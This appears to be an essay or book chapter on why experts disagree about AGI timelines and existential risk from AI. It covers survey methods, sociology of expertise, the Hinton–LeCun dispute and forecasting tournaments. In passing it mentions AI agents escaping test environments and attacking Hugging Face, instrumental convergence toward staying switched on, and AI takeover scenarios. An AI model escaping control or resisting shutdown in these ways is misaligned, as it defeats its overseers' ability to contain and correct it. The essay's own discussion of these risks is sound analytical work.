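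A smaller change in wording also shifts the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing every task. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording gives the more accurate forecast, so it weights the two equally.

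The answers also go out of date. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, respondents collectively expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help, so many respondents would probably name an earlier date now.

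Experts surveyed more recently do not always expect AGI sooner. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. If they also see an 80% chance that it arrives by then, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, and these answers also came before that autumn's results.

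The institute also asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. An early version of its report presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, rather than as a forecast of the panel's opinions. The institute restored the original wording after a blogger called titotal criticized this, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

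Experts are most often skeptical when asked whether current methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report *Future of AI Research*. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted. Neither figure measures how soon respondents expect AGI. Over 40% of those polled by Cybernews thought AGI either existed already or could arrive within two years, so some of those who think a breakthrough is needed may well expect one soon.

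### Two questions about danger

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. Judging by these answers, people who dismiss the danger are a minority.

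A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand in the summer of 2025. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. By this measure nearly all of the respondents look like skeptics, and Karanam presents the result as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

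The two results are compatible. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but 97% of them worried more about something else, AI Impacts would find a median estimate of 10%, and the London team would find that 3% named extinction as their greatest worry. An open-ended question about the greatest worry doesn't record a respondent's other worries. Only 1.3% of the London respondents named environmental harm, but that doesn't mean the other 98.7% think AI does the environment no harm.

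AI Impacts found the same ranking among its own respondents. In December 2024, 83% of them thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 10%.

The London figure also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. She counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, they come to 10.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. But 5.1% of respondents worried most about hype, more than named existential risk. Some skeptics can be identified only because they volunteered their doubts, like the respondent who worried about people misusing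 "stupid" AI and not about a superintelligence going rogue.

AI Impacts' question has the opposite weakness. Because it mentions extinction and requires a number, it can record a worry that the respondent had never had. The number may also depend on what else the respondent has in mind. In a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million if they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a person whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5% or 10%. That is a good reply, though it assumes that people have a real estimate before anyone asks.

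Even within one survey, the share of experts who appear skeptical can depend on which statement they are asked about. Severin Field, whose survey of 111 experts is covered below, found that 77% agreed technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

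People often leave out the survey question's wording when they quote the results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State public affairs channel TVW in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the 10% covered extinction or a comparable loss of human power. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of that respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that calling the whole figure a risk of extinction can mislead.

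### Who replied, and who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would.

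Part of his complaint is hard to dispute, because a person who thinks such a machine is impossible has to set that view aside before saying how good or bad it would be. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says her team took steps to avoid attracting mainly worried people. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also offered payment and sent reminders so that people with no special interest in the topic would reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

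The team's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as the median for all respondents in 2023. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because they feared such machines. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety specialists were too few to move the median much.

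This deals well with the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey, but not with the possibility that skeptics stayed away, as Dietterich did. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. In 2024 it asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Twelve replied, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common that motive is.

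Differences in who chose to reply could change the result considerably. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. If researchers who put it below 10% were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all invited researchers would be only 51/(51 + 2 × 49), or about 34%. If the more worried researchers were half as likely to reply, the share would be about 68%. Nobody knows whether either imbalance existed, but with a 10% response rate, either is possible.

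The London survey may be more prone to this problem. AI Impacts reports a 4% response rate for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which is almost certainly the same survey, judging by its size. The people who answered "What worries you most about AI?" may also have been unusual, even though the question didn't mention extinction.

Who is surveyed can affect the result much more than how the question is worded. Müller and Bostrom found that participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the field's most cited authors gave it 8%. At the conference, 65% of those invited replied, against 29% of the most cited authors, so the conference counted for far more in the combined average of 18%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question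 to people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was in the range of 40% to 60%, against 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The wording and the date also differed, but part of the gap clearly comes from surveying people who chose to attend an event about existential risk.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may also include too many people who believe in their own field's potential. The AI Impacts survey, however, probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This may make the field look more skeptical than it is. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found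 academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies, though this difference does not show which group has better judgment.

### Do skeptics know less about AI safety?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) examined the reasons behind people's answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AGI and its dangers, and said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The study therefore measures doubt about timing, method and danger, but Field did not ask for dates or probabilities.

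Many of the experts barely knew the safety concepts. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Geoffrey Hinton's argument about subgoals is a version of it. In the detailed results, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which is inconsistent with the detailed results.) The alignment problem was equally unfamiliar to 33%. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these concepts.

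Field favors the explanation that doubt about the risks comes partly from ignorance of the concepts. This is plausible, because someone who has never encountered the argument for instrumental convergence may easily assume that people could just switch off a dangerous system. Experts who agreed with that assumption also tended to think the risks were overstated. If Field is right, explaining the concepts clearly, as he recommends, would make some skeptics more concerned.

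But concern could also lead to familiarity. A student who already worries about AI reads the safety literature and learns its vocabulary, while one who finds the worry silly doesn't. Teaching the skeptical student that vocabulary might not change their mind. People who believe in astrology can usually name more of its terms than people who don't, but that difference isn't evidence for astrology, and a similar one isn't evidence against AI safety.

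Field's data can't distinguish between these readings, because he measured familiarity and concern in the same people at the same time. Both readings predict that familiarity and concern will be correlated, and both may be partly true.

Field's recruitment of participants adds to the problem. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety where he was based. People join such a fellowship because the subject interests them, and they learn its terms while there. There were also very few safety researchers. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

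In an experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Random assignment can show whether reading a warning changes minds, but there were fewer than 30 people per reading, and reading a few paragraphs is very different from knowing a literature. To test his explanation properly, someone would have to offer a longer course to a random half of a group of skeptics and compare the two halves months later.

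AI Impacts' much larger survey only weakly supports the idea that experts doubt the risk because they know little about it. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't, and the median among those who had thought least was still 5%. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the difference should have been larger, although the survey measured how much researchers had thought about the subject, not whether they knew its technical terms.

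Safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could say that these researchers worry because they know too little about how AI systems work, and Field's data could not rule that out either.

### How many, and how far apart

The share of experts who count as skeptics about danger depends on the cutoff used. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. About half put it below 10%.

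Researchers may not realize how far apart their forecasts are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts varied very widely.

Some experts refuse to give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, while others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak. A third group said people know far too little to make an estimate. These experts doubt both the forecast and any assurance that AI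 is safe, so counting them on either side would misrepresent them.

In public debate, the number of skeptics may matter more than their share. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 addresses in 2024. If those who replied were typical, nearly 10,000 of these researchers would put the risk below 10%. With the lopsided response rates supposed earlier, the number would be between about 6,500 and 13,000, and the rest would put the risk at 10% or more. Either way, a journalist or politician looking for a published AI researcher to dismiss or confirm the danger would have thousands to choose from.

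## Whose expertise counts?

Each side of the dispute could cite thousands of published AI researchers, so a job title is not enough to decide whom to believe. Many of those researchers learned to distrust grand forecasts because others in their field had made promises they didn't keep. Two of the critics who argued most forcefully for that distrust, a philosopher and an expert on fluid flow, came from outside AI.

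### How AI researchers learned caution

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

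The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that AI programs had done well on simple problems and then stalled on harder ones. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who took a few early successes as a sign that they would soon make gold. In his view, people do not think only by following explicit rules. A good chess player notices a promising part of the board without checking every move, and a listener usually understands an ambiguous sentence without first listing its possible meanings.

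Many AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus as someone who didn't understand their work. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology subtitled his reply "A Budget of Fallacies", and in 1967 a program written there beat Dreyfus at chess. The game did not refute his argument about rules, and rule-based AI later ran into roughly the problems he had described. But his argument is weaker against today's systems, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

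James Lighthill, the expert on fluid flow, had a more direct effect on funding. The British Science Research Council asked him to review AI research and published his report in 1973. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but little in trying to link the two by building general-purpose robots. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at each step, it must consider 810,000 sequences to look four steps ahead and about 656 billion to look eight steps ahead. A method that solves a simplified problem can therefore be useless on a real one. The council cut its support for AI sharply after the report.

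In the 1980s, companies began investing again, this time in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Interest collapsed late in the decade and stayed low into the early 1990s. Afterwards, some researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" when describing their work, and as late as 2008 people in the field still worried about another AI winter.

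In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the long-term future of the field. The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and it attributed "radical views" on these subjects to "futurists and science-fiction authors". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes its conclusions in a 2021 survey.

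The AI winters are a good reason to doubt the dates enthusiasts predict, but a weaker reason to think current methods will fail, because the earlier methods failed for particular reasons. A skeptic who cites the winters should be able to name an old obstacle that remains or a new one. Proponents who cite the chess prediction have a similar problem, because although it eventually came true, the winning program was useless for almost everything else.

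### Who belongs to the core set?

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational waves, later worked with Robert Evans on who should have a say in technical arguments. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. They have enough skill and tacit knowledge to take part fully, for instance by performing experiments in a specialized science (review of the pair's later book, *American Scientist*, 2008). People with interactional expertise can discuss the work competently with those who do it, but can't do it themselves.

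Interactional expertise can be considerable. In a 2006 test, Collins answered questions about gravitational-wave physics, and most of the physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were which. Collins and Evans think that art critics, who have this kind of expertise, may be better judges of art than artists, because artists make their work for an audience. In science, they give more weight to the judgment of practising scientists.

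Collins and Evans call the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a disputed question its core set. It is often only a dozen people or half a dozen groups. In the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the core set was mainly the physicists who built detectors and analyzed the recordings. Collins and Evans argue that scientists outside the relevant specialty have no more authority on a technical question than other citizens, and that people without degrees can be experts if they have the right experience.

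No single group of specialists covers the whole forecast of superintelligence, because it combines claims about different things. Researchers at a few companies, and outside evaluators such as METR who have seen unpublished results, are closest to the question of how quickly the newest models are improving. Economists who study how firms adopt technology know more about the speed of social change. Nobody has full hands-on expertise in whether people could control a machine far more capable than themselves, because nobody has worked with such a machine.

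By this standard, many of the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys are outside the core set on most of the questions they answered. A computer vision specialist can follow a paper on language models more easily than a lawyer can, but may never have trained a large language model or studied how to forecast progress. This applies equally to respondents who dismiss the danger and those who fear it.

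Outsiders may still sound surer than insiders. Collins and Evans say that in science "distance lends enchantment". Members of a core set keep hearing one another's objections, so they reach certainty slowly. Other scientists learn about the work from articles and conversations that leave out most of the objections. People who act on the results also have little use for small uncertainties, because they must usually decide whether or not to fund something.

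As METR's findings about Anthropic spread, popular accounts reduced the wide range of estimates to a single figure of two years of progress in one year.

Collins and Evans also describe a problem they call the expert's regress. If the real experts are the people who turn out to be right, nobody can identify them until the argument is over. Paul Christiano will look like the expert governments should have listened to if an AI takeover happens by 2029, and Arvind Narayanan will if AI instead spreads through the economy over decades. Lawmakers can't wait to find out, so Collins and Evans would have them look for relevant experience, which everyone can examine in advance. That works well for gravitational waves, where few people would dispute that building a detector is relevant, but people still disagree about what counts as relevant experience of superintelligence.

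### Drawing a line around real science

The people in a dispute often try to decide who belongs in it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he argued that by separating science from non-science, scientists can win authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

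One of Gieryn's cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the boundary of science differently for different opponents. When he argued against religious authority, he emphasized that science was useful and rested on observation. To set scientists apart from engineers and mechanics, he emphasized that scientists pursued theoretical knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete, and he chose the one that helped him at the time.

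Skeptics have often defined expertise in a way that excludes people who warn of danger from superintelligence. Yampolskiy has collected the labels they use, which include "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious", "magical thinking" and "Terminator-like fantasies". The 2009 panel was politer, but it also associated the idea of an intelligence explosion with futurists and novelists. It did not name the idea's originator, I. J. Good, a professional statistician who had worked with Alan Turing.

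Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and he finds that consensus mainly in the AI safety community. But people tend to join that community because they already take the risk seriously, so their agreement is little evidence that the risk is real, just as a consensus among theologians that God exists would be little evidence to an atheist. He also complains that the public listens to "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists on the subject, though he adds that the skeptics are smart and ethical people.

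Boundary-work can still separate experts from non-experts correctly. Astronomers protect their authority when they exclude astrologers, and they are also right about astrology. The historian Steven Shapin showed that local politics had influenced what scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to observe in the brain. Collins and Evans write that it would nevertheless have been absurd to consult Edinburgh's politicians about the brain's structure.

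### Are the builders experts on the danger?

Yampolskiy has a better argument for discounting some famous skeptics. He points out that most AI researchers do not study safety, and that skill in building a technology is different from skill in judging its dangers. A software developer, for example, is not necessarily an expert on computer security.

Yampolskiy's comparison with emergency exits only partly supports his argument. Fire-safety engineers do know things that cement experts don't, partly because investigators have studied how people escaped burning buildings or failed to. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence. He concedes that superintelligent systems don't exist and that researchers therefore can't test their safety. For that reason, he calls doubt about their dangers skepticism and reserves the word "denial" for doubt about the risks of existing AI.

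In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He didn't object to raising awareness or sketching possibilities. If he was right, specialists in AI risk had no tested subject to be experts on, however much they had read and written.

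Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published a great deal. This is a poor answer, because a large literature can be based on a mistake, as it was with phrenology. Their better reply is that AI systems are already in use, so safety work can proceed alongside development instead of waiting for a finished AGI.

That reply has grown stronger since 2015, because researchers can now study agents that break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. These agents are much less capable than the systems that worry Geoffrey Hinton, but a person who has spent years investigating such incidents has contributory expertise on how current AI systems escape control. It is still unclear how much of that expertise would apply to a superintelligent system.

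Yampolskiy's argument about the wrong experts applies to both sides. By that argument, inventing neural networks qualifies neither Yann LeCun to dismiss the danger nor Hinton to confirm it. People who cite only one man's scientific prizes are using them to support a conclusion they had already reached.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. He developed his alternative while studying nuclear missiles. The engineers and scientists who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy had some doubts because they knew how much judgment had gone into the figures. People who were committed to the missile program but only used the figures were more confident. The greatest uncertainty was among people alienated from the program or committed to a rival technology, such as supporters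 of bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

The pattern partly fits AI on the question of whether people can keep it under control. Hinton, Christiano and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have all worked on the technology and doubt that it is safe. A manager who buys an AI product and reads its safety documentation would be in the trough, reassured by conclusions whose weak points only the specialists know.

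Alarm often reflects uncertainty. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance is much less sure of the outcome than someone who gives it 0.1%. Many alarmed insiders are unsure that the technology is safe, as MacKenzie's scheme would predict, but the scheme doesn't predict the few who are almost sure of disaster.

MacKenzie's pattern fits poorly when the question is how capable AI will become. In the interviews by Severin Field and his colleagues, researchers at the leading companies had fewer doubts about AI's power than academics did, the opposite of what the pattern predicts. One explanation is that they had seen results that outsiders hadn't, and another is that they were also committed users. Staff at an AI company build the models, rely on them every day and own shares in the business, so they belong to two of MacKenzie's groups.

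LeCun fits the scheme better than most. He is a leading expert on neural networks whose company pursues an alternative to language models, so MacKenzie would count him among those committed to a rival technology. His doubt is therefore unsurprising, but not necessarily wrong. Supporters of bombers also had selfish reasons to question missile accuracy, and some of their questions were good.

People are not always the best judges of their own work. Someone who has spent ten years building a climate model may grow attached to it and miss an error that is obvious to a colleague who compares its output with weather records. The same could happen to an engineer who has spent years on a language model, or to a safety researcher who has spent years on a theory of how such models will turn against people.

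### Sound facts for opposite conclusions

Competent, honest experts may disagree because they come from different disciplines. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, made this argument in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). He thought people with opposing views on a complicated public question could usually each assemble legitimate facts to support their views. In his account, much of what looks like scientific uncertainty arises because several sound bodies of knowledge don't fit together.

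One of Sarewitz's cases was genetically modified maize. In 2001 two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported finding genes from modified plants in traditional Mexican varieties, and a bitter argument followed. Sarewitz connected the argument to the difference between ecologists, who study how complicated systems produce surprises, and molecular biologists, who study how to change an organism in a controlled way. Both groups had real knowledge, and each tended to notice the facts its training had taught it to look for.

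Superintelligence involves at least four disciplines that could disagree like this:

- Machine-learning researchers can point to benchmark scores and to the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, both of which have risen quickly.
- Neuroscientists can point out that a child learns to speak from millions of words, while a leading language model trains on trillions, and that a brain runs on about 20 watts.
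- Economists can show that electricity took decades to change how factories worked.
- Forecasters can show that predictions of sudden, enormous change have usually been wrong.

Proponents and skeptics can both accept all of these facts. Each discipline also has facts that favor the other side. The brain is proof that a physical system can be intelligent, which makes superintelligence look more feasible. Some economic models predict explosive growth if machines can replace researchers. A forecaster who extends METR's trend line will get a much earlier date than one who starts from how bold predictions have usually turned out.

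Sarewitz expected more research to make some controversies worse, because each side would find new facts to use. He wanted people to argue openly about their values before asking science for help. This is good advice for deciding whether to slow AI development, which depends partly on how much risk people will accept. It is less useful for predicting whether superintelligence will exist by 2035, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

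Experts in different disciplines may also be answering different questions. Machine-learning researchers who expect AI to be able to do most office work soon and economists who expect companies to take 20 years to reorganize around it could both be right. Their forecasts conflict only when one group extends its findings into the other's subject, for example when an engineer predicts mass unemployment from a benchmark or an economist infers from slow adoption that the technology has stalled.

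### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

A layperson who can't judge the technical questions may still be able to judge the experts. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence for doing so: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Hinton and LeCun are a good test of this list because they have similar training but opposite views on the danger of superintelligence.

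A layperson can rarely check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back. He warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker is a skilled debater. LeCun attributes the attack on Hugging Face to poor enclosures, which doesn't address Hinton's worry about systems far more capable than their builders. Hinton hasn't shown that such a system would want to get out. A layperson can learn from the exchange where the two disagree, but neither man has clearly answered the other.

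*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later essay on Goldman's problem, is even less hopeful about laypeople who try to settle the issue for themselves. It calls that approach "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them a large advantage.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. That expert's belief favors the claim by 2 to 1, and the same belief reached independently by ten such experts favors it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to 1. If nine of the ten copy the first, the evidence is still only 2 to 1. Goldman shows that even partial copying can add no evidence. A follower who agrees with the leader 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong, adds nothing.

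An expert's agreement adds some evidence when it follows a critical examination. Christiano's forecasts influenced Hinton, so Hinton's support strengthens them only to the extent that he would have noticed if they were wrong. Likewise, each researcher who looked into the risk and sided with LeCun adds some support for LeCun's view, but a thousand who only repeat their teachers' caution may add little more than one of them would.

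Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which puts him slightly ahead on credentials. But the judges rewarded both men for work on neural networks, not for forecasting or for research on controlling AI. Goldman treats credentials as a sign that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods. There are no established experts in controlling superintelligence who could certify that either man has mastered it.

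**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun has a company to promote, while Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. That is some reason to trust Hinton more, though he has become famous for his warnings and also has something to lose by withdrawing them. Goldman adds that laypeople find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole research community shares.

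Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may become one that anybody can answer later. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but everyone can see whether it happens. Hinton and LeCun were both right about neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on them, so that success doesn't help anyone choose between the two men. Each has also been wrong in the direction one would expect from his current views. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still training them in 2026. In 2022 LeCun said a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens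 in such situations.

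## Do the two sides converge when they forecast and argue together?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce the disagreement by having the two sides argue with each other, first in a large tournament in 2022 and then in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. The participants learned a good deal about why they disagreed, but very few changed their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments at predicting events, mostly political and economic ones within a year or two. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

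*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the process. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

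The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so for later dates the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will forecast. They also paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted the others' forecasts well.

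An obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that a person can predict opinions well without predicting events well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That would support the skeptics' view if the scores measured accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

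These were the median estimates for AI, where "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Yet both groups ranked AI first when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A person who thinks the probability of a risk is under 1% can still think it gets too little attention.

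### Why so few people moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. In support, it notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

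This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s will also give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an extreme one for 2100. A lasting gap doesn't by itself show bias either, because people who start far apart can stay far apart even when they update correctly on the same evidence. But these points don't explain as well why months of argument moved people so little in either direction.

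Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thin. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to examine his reasons for disagreeing. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causes, the man could imagine a solution.

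Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. According to other comments on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Commenters also reported that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually committed to the subject, and perhaps to their view of it.

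The tournament's results did lead at least one outsider, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He joked that he had no duty to lower it further, since the superforecasters and experts had not deferred to each other either.

### What the first results showed

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions, out of 172 by its count. The experts had done better on AI. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also gives the probabilities that each group had assigned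 to the results on three benchmarks:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent, but the true figure is much lower because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The result is still evidence against assuming that superforecasters are the safer guide to AI progress. Williams, who sympathizes with the skeptics, cites the 2.3% as evidence that the forecasting record on AI capabilities favors the people he affectionately calls crazy.

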